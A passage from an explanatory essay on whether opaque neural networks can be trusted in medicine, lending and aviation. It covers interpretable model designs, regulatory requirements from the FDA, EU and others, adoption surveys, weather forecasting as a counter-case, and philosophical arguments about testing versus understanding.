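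One response is the prototype network, which during training picks out parts of training images as typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird species. It classifies a new image by adding up weighted similarities to these examples, so the similarities are part of the calculation and not a later approximation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities. Rudin also suggests that a readable model would have exposed the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, but this is doubtful because most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. A patch of lung could match a prototype because both came from the same scanner, and the match would look sensible to a doctor.

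In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates concepts that doctors can name, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and a simple model predicts the diagnosis from these alone. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported fluid can correct that concept and get a new prediction. However, someone has to label the concepts in many training images, and the model loses accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important.

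The concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage, although it differs from leakage between training and test data. Suppose the network gives fluid a probability of 0.8 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.9 in those from another, when fluid is present in both. A doctor would read both as "fluid present", but the final model can use the difference to predict different risks for the two hospitals. If it gives this concept a weight of 40, the difference adds 4 to the log-odds, enough to raise the predicted risk from 12% to 88%.

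Leakage is most likely when the builder trains both parts together, because the concept network can then improve the final prediction by adjusting its probabilities. Training the concept network first reduces the problem, but its probabilities may still vary with the scanner. Passing on only "yes" or "no" would prevent leakage through the probabilities, but it would also discard real uncertainty about whether there is fluid, which can make the diagnosis less accurate.

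## Approval, use in practice and whether testing can replace understanding

Opacity has not stopped regulators from approving neural networks for high-risk fields, though hospitals and banks could still leave them unused. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 medical devices that use AI, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About 76% are for radiology, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports, and radiology relies heavily on deep networks.

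### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices fall into the middle class and reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). This procedure requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

When no equivalent exists, the FDA can define a new type of device and set conditions for it. It did this for a program by the company Caption Health that estimates how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The conditions, which appear in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), now bind every program of the same type. The manufacturer must:

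- describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations
- describe the training data and how people labelled them
- test the program on independent data, with enough cases from each important subgroup to give a confidence interval for that subgroup
- tell users when the program may fail, for example on poor images

The manufacturer does not have to provide rules a doctor can read, state the uncertainty of each patient's measurement, or explain why it chose this network over another. But the condition on subgroups is demanding. If a program gives an acceptable measurement for 45 of 50 patients examined with one type of scanner, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from about 79% to 96%.

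Readability matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates. Under US law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) suggests meeting this condition with a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and with details such as which of the patient's values are missing. The methods described this way can include AI, so even here the FDA does not require readable rules.

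Readability alone also does not exempt software from regulation. Software that analyses medical images or signals is always a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A sepsis alarm would need to satisfy the FDA even if it were a five-line point score.

Manufacturers seem to have more trouble with testing than with opacity. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that every submission the FDA cleared for one type of product over several years had first been put on hold, each time partly because of deficient performance tests or results. Many of these manufacturers already had a similar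 authorised device. The FDA was also concerned about the limits of monitoring devices after approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal may not be final, since the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a further notice on the exemption in September.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

A US lender may use a black-box model, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires it to give applicants the specific principal reasons it refused them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

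The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose a score deducts 10 points for each recent credit application and 1 point for each percentage point of income spent on debt. An applicant has made three recent applications and spends 40% of income on debt.

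| Compared with | Their applications | Their debt | Points lost on applications | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 35% | 20 | 5 |
| Applicants who just passed | 1 | 15% | 20 | 25 |

The main reason is recent applications in the first comparison and debt in the second. The law therefore allows some ambiguity even in a score that anyone can read. A lender with a neural network also has to choose an explanation method. These methods often disagree, and some can name a false reason. Under the commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but Shapley values do not guarantee this when inputs are correlated.

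Amendments to Regulation B took effect in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit, but it reports that the amendments abolished the "effects test". Under that test, a lending policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because it put a protected group at a disadvantage. Lenders now have one fewer legal reason to examine how a black-box model treats different groups.

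US bank regulators have also relaxed their guidance on models. From 2011 they expected banks to document the reasons for a model's design, compare its predictions with outcomes, and have independent staff challenge it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that framework in April 2026. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

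The guidance does not bind those banks. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for ignoring it. KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor management of its models is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

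### Aviation and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing all four premises. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers software that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, justify their choice of model and training method, and give a quantified guarantee of how well the model will perform on new data. It also asks for explanations suited to each user, so an engineer investigating an accident would get more detail than a pilot in flight. The paper is guidance, and EASA proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.

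The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider must test the system's accuracy, state it in the instructions, and document the main design choices and the reasons for them. The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and a person must be able to oversee and override it.

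The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient could not use it to ask about an ordinary network that reads X-rays.

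Under the original text, the high-risk requirements would apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

| Source | Readable rules | Stated uncertainty | Justified choice of model | Tested performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
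| FDA conditions for imaging software | No | For average results only | No, only a description | Yes, including subgroups |
| US Regulation B | No, but reasons for each refusal | No | No | Only if the score uses age |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable |
| EASA guidance, 2024 | No, but explanations for users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
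| EU AI Act | No, but users must be able to interpret outputs | Accuracy figures only | Yes, in the documentation | Yes |

No regulator in the table requires a model that a person can reduce to simple rules, so Premise 1 is not a legal barrier to using a network in any of these fields. Lenders in particular, though, need some way to explain individual decisions. These regulators most often ask for tested performance.

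### What holds adoption back

Approval does not guarantee use. For *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion claims from 2018 to 2023 and found 67,306 for AI assessments of coronary artery disease, 15,097 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and far fewer for almost all other AI uses. These figures are several years old and exclude programs that hospitals cannot bill for separately, so they understate current use. But they suggest that hospitals were slow to adopt most of the devices the FDA had authorised.

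Poon, Lemak and colleagues surveyed 43 US health systems for *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). Ninety percent had introduced AI for medical imaging in at least part of the organisation. When asked about barriers, 77% named immature tools, 47% financial concerns and 40% uncertainty about regulation. "Immature" might mean that doctors can't understand a tool, but it could equally mean that the tool is unreliable or badly integrated.

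In 2024 the American Medical Association asked 1,183 physicians what they would need before adopting AI. Most wanted a channel for reporting problems (88%), assurances about privacy (87%) and integration with their medical-records system (84%). Two thirds already used AI, up from 38% a year earlier, though much of this use was for paperwork rather than diagnosis.

The way hospitals adopt predictive models suggests that opacity is not their main worry. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% of 2,425 surveyed hospitals used such models, usually supplied by their records-system vendor. Of the hospitals that used them, only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital that distrusted a model because nobody could understand how it worked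 would presumably want to test it. The Epic sepsis model similarly spread to hundreds of hospitals that could not inspect it.

Banks are similar. In *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority report that 75% of the 118 firms surveyed already used AI, and that 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The firms named data protection as the biggest regulatory constraint. The biggest non-regulatory constraint was the safety and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skills. The firms considered most of their uses to be of low importance, so the survey is weaker evidence about decisions such as refusing a mortgage.

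Readable models also go unused. Wyatt and Altman (1995), in *Prognostic Models: Clinically Useful or Quickly Forgotten?*, asked why doctors ignored most published models, which were then mainly regressions and point scores. They blamed a lack of clinical credibility, which includes whether doctors can follow the model, but also a lack of evidence that the models were accurate, worked elsewhere and improved care.

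None of these surveys can isolate the effect of opacity. Respondents usually choose from a list of barriers, and opacity may contribute to some of the others. For example, a hospital's lawyers might worry less about liability if doctors could check each prediction. A better test would offer hospitals a readable model and an equally accurate black box at the same price. On the existing evidence, opacity is an obstacle, but probably a smaller one than cost, poor integration and doubts about whether the tools work.

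### Weather forecasting as a counter-case

Weather forecasts can also be a matter of life and death, since officials use them to decide whether to evacuate a coast. Yet forecasters adopted very large neural networks within about three years of the first competitive results. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put its network AIFS into operation in February 2025. It works as follows:

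1. A conventional system combines millions of observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This step still uses a physics-based model.
2. The network takes this estimate, and the one from six hours before, and predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead.
3. It then treats its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

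ECMWF's neural network for weather forecasting, AIFS, learned from several decades of past weather without being programmed with the laws of motion. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than leading physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and kept its own physics-based model running alongside it.

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so in July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version that produces 50 slightly different forecasts. These are runs of one network, unlike the deep ensembles described earlier. ECMWF trained it with a variant of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, a simple version is

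CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The second average covers all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the actual temperature is 21. The average error is 1.67 and the average difference between members is 1.78, so the score is 1.67 minus half of 1.78, or 0.78. If all three had predicted 20, the score would be 1, and if all three had predicted 18, it would be 3. A wide spread improves the score when the ensemble is likely to be wrong and worsens it when the ensemble could have been precise.

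Other networks have done well by this measure. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast scored better on 97.2% of them.

Weather forecasters could accept opaque neural networks because they quickly find out whether the forecasts are wrong. They can check a forecast for tomorrow at thousands of places once the day has passed, and they also check whether the stated probabilities are calibrated. The forecast does not change the weather, so the comparison is fair. Forecasters could also test the networks on decades of archived weather before relying on them, and compare them with a physics-based forecast every day.

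The older, physics-based weather models are hardly transparent either, since no forecaster can follow a supercomputer's enormous number of calculations from start to finish. But scientists know the equations behind these models, which matters for storms stronger than any in a neural model's training data.

### Fields without such feedback

Errors come to light more slowly in most high-risk fields. Suppose a diagnostic program's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A hospital would need about 250 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. A weather centre can verify far more forecasts than that in a day, although forecasts for neighbouring places are not independent. A clinic that confirms two diagnoses a week would need more than two years. For a program that predicts five-year survival, even the first results would take five years.

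Some errors are never discovered. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a program got worse. According to Carey, the FDA replied that a program's error may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the true state of the disease. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alarm is false.

In lending and medicine, acting on a prediction can also hide its errors. Suppose a lender's network accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. If half of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the network has wrongly refused 150 people, but the lender's records would show only a low default rate of 5% among those accepted. In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if treatment then saves the patient. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data arose because treatment had changed the outcomes.

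Researchers can sometimes create feedback on predictions when none would otherwise exist. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CASP, a series of competitions in which teams predict the shapes of proteins whose structures other scientists have determined but not yet published. Because nobody can train on the answers, biologists could see that the neural network AlphaFold2 had overtaken earlier methods without having to understand how it worked.

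But such tests need known correct answers and cases that represent the intended use. Schwartz and colleagues warn that both are becoming harder to get. Developers of large pretrained models often don't know exactly what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a test case is new. Available data also tend to come from well-studied cases. Before an effort to find novel proteins, more than 70% of newly determined structures were at least 95% similar in sequence to earlier ones. A model could have done well on those and still failed on unfamiliar proteins.

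### London: medicine already relies on what works

The philosopher Alex John London defends black boxes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Doctors have also often abandoned treatments that had a convincing explanation, because trials showed that the treatments did not work. London concludes that doctors should judge a prediction model as they judge a drug, by careful tests of its accuracy on the task they mean to use it for.

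MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, is a good example of such a test. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports its first results, from 80,033 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan as usual. For the other half, an AI program first rated the risk, and usually only high-risk scans went to two radiologists. Screening with the program detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. False alarms were equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers could measure these results without understanding how the program rated a scan.

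The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a trial of aspirin measures whether patients who take it do better, whereas most studies of prediction models measure only whether the predictions are correct. The pneumonia models would have passed an accuracy test despite having learned the asthma pattern. A randomised trial that used them to decide whom to send home might have exposed the pattern, but only by harming some patients with asthma. London's standard is therefore safe only if hospitals test whether decisions based on a model help patients, as well as whether its predictions are correct, and few do. It also helps to examine how a model works before the trial, because this can reveal errors before they harm anyone.

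### Durán and Jongsma: trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify a doctor in believing a prediction. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, and so on. They instead propose computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time.

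Doctors can't observe reliability directly, so Durán and Jongsma list signs of it: developers have verified the software and validated its results, the results hold up under small changes to the model's assumptions, similar methods have succeeded before, and experts in the field helped design and assess the system. This list is broader than London's standard, since a program could have good test results but a poor record elsewhere.

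They also distinguish believing a prediction from acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient has a 30% risk of dying, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants. A reliable prediction is therefore not enough to justify a treatment. This distinction answers the common objection that black boxes would take decisions away from patients, but only if doctors treat the prediction as one consideration among others.

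### Scorzato: an error estimate needs assumptions

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, replies that good test results are never enough. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and they can disagree about the next case. Data alone therefore cannot establish how reliable a prediction is.
2. Every error estimate depends on assumptions about which models are serious alternatives.
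3. Scientists can judge those assumptions when they are few and simple, as in established theories.
4. For a deep network, the assumptions include the starting weights and the training data, because nobody knows which of these details affect the outcome.
5. Such assumptions are too complex for anyone to review, so an estimate of the network's reliability is less plausible.

Scorzato calls a model interpretable to the extent that its assumptions are simple, so a person need not be able to follow every calculation. Scientists run simulations with millions of steps that no one could follow, but a few equations determine the result. A physics-based weather model is therefore more interpretable than a neural network, even though both need a supercomputer or something like it. Logistic regression also does well by this standard, because its inputs and the training data fix its coefficients.

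D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds support the fourth step, but the conclusion is too broad. Suppose a finished network classifies 920 of 1,000 randomly chosen patients correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 90% to 94%, however many weights it has. This calculation assumes only that these patients are a random sample of the patients the hospital will use the network on. It doesn't depend on the starting weights, because the network no longer changes.

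Scorzato would answer that the assumption about future patients is the one in dispute and that nobody can guarantee it, but nobody can guarantee it for a drug trial or a point score either. His argument is stronger as a claim about what happens when the assumption fails. Users of a regression can say which measurements it depends on and therefore when to stop relying on it. With a deep network, they often do not know what it responds to, so they cannot state the conditions in which it works. Scorzato also accepts that networks cause no problem when someone checks each result independently, as when a chemist tests a compound proposed by a network.

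### A rare event

It is hard to show by testing alone that a failure is very rare. If a system has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

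Testing medical programs raises the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that a program misses no more than 5% of cases of a disease, a researcher needs at least 59 patients who have it, and the program must recognise all of them. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a screening study would need roughly 590,000 people to find that many. Even MASAI, a trial of about 106,000 women, was too small to show whether its program reduced the number of cancers that came to light between screenings. Its final results, published in 2026, gave rates of 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. That is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce.

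London's comparison with drugs holds up fairly well here. A trial of 3,000 patients can't rule out a fatal side effect in one patient in 2,000, and doctors prescribe the drug anyway while regulators collect reports of harm. But someone has to notice a harm before reporting it, and a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a sudden death after an injection. Durán and Jongsma's standard holds up less well, because a program can be right most of the time and still miss every case of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. Those misses would make it wrong only 0.1% of the time.

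Evidence from weather forecasting supports Scorzato's side. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, removed all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from a neural weather model's training data and tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. It was as accurate on ordinary weather as a version trained on all the data but could not forecast these storms properly, a failure that average scores alone would not have revealed. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model had some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Physics-based models also make errors in extreme storms, but their equations do not depend on earlier examples of such storms.

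Understanding a model helps with rare events only when the model's assumptions still hold. A point score lets a doctor see what it would predict for a patient with an extremely high heart rate, but the prediction may be wrong if the training data contained no such patient. Besides testing and understanding, engineers can sometimes have a computer check every possible situation, as they could with the ACAS Xu decision diagrams. This requires a limited set of inputs and a precise statement of what the system should do, and diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray has neither.

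### A changed population

When the population changes, old test results may no longer apply. London would have the network tested again, just as regulators may ask for a new trial before doctors give a drug to children. Retesting is sound, but networks need it more often than drugs do. A drug acts on the body in much the same way in two neighbouring hospitals, whereas Zech and colleagues' networks relied on differences between hospitals that had nothing to do with the patients' lungs. The manufacturer may also retrain a network after approval. The FDA's conditions for imaging software allow this within an agreed plan, if the manufacturer retests the new version and tells users what has changed.

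Among Durán and Jongsma's signs of reliability, expert knowledge is more useful in this situation than a record of success. The record comes from the old population and can create false confidence. A radiologist may know that a new scanner produces different images and ask for a test before anyone uses the network on those images.

Scorzato's argument is strongest here, though simple models can fail too. The first Epic sepsis model was a regression, and it did badly in Michigan. A list of its inputs would not have revealed the flawed definition of sepsis, but a doctor who saw antibiotics on the list could have guessed that the model would often flag sepsis after clinicians already suspected it.

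A hospital with a new group of patients can often check whether the network works for them by testing it on a few hundred of them before relying on it. Regulators do not generally require this, and according to Nong and colleagues' survey, many hospitals don't do it. Such testing isn't possible in time when outcomes take years to arrive, or at all when the decision prevents anyone from observing them, as when a lender refuses a loan and never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. In those cases somebody has to judge beforehand whether the network depends on something that has changed, which requires some knowledge of what it has learned.
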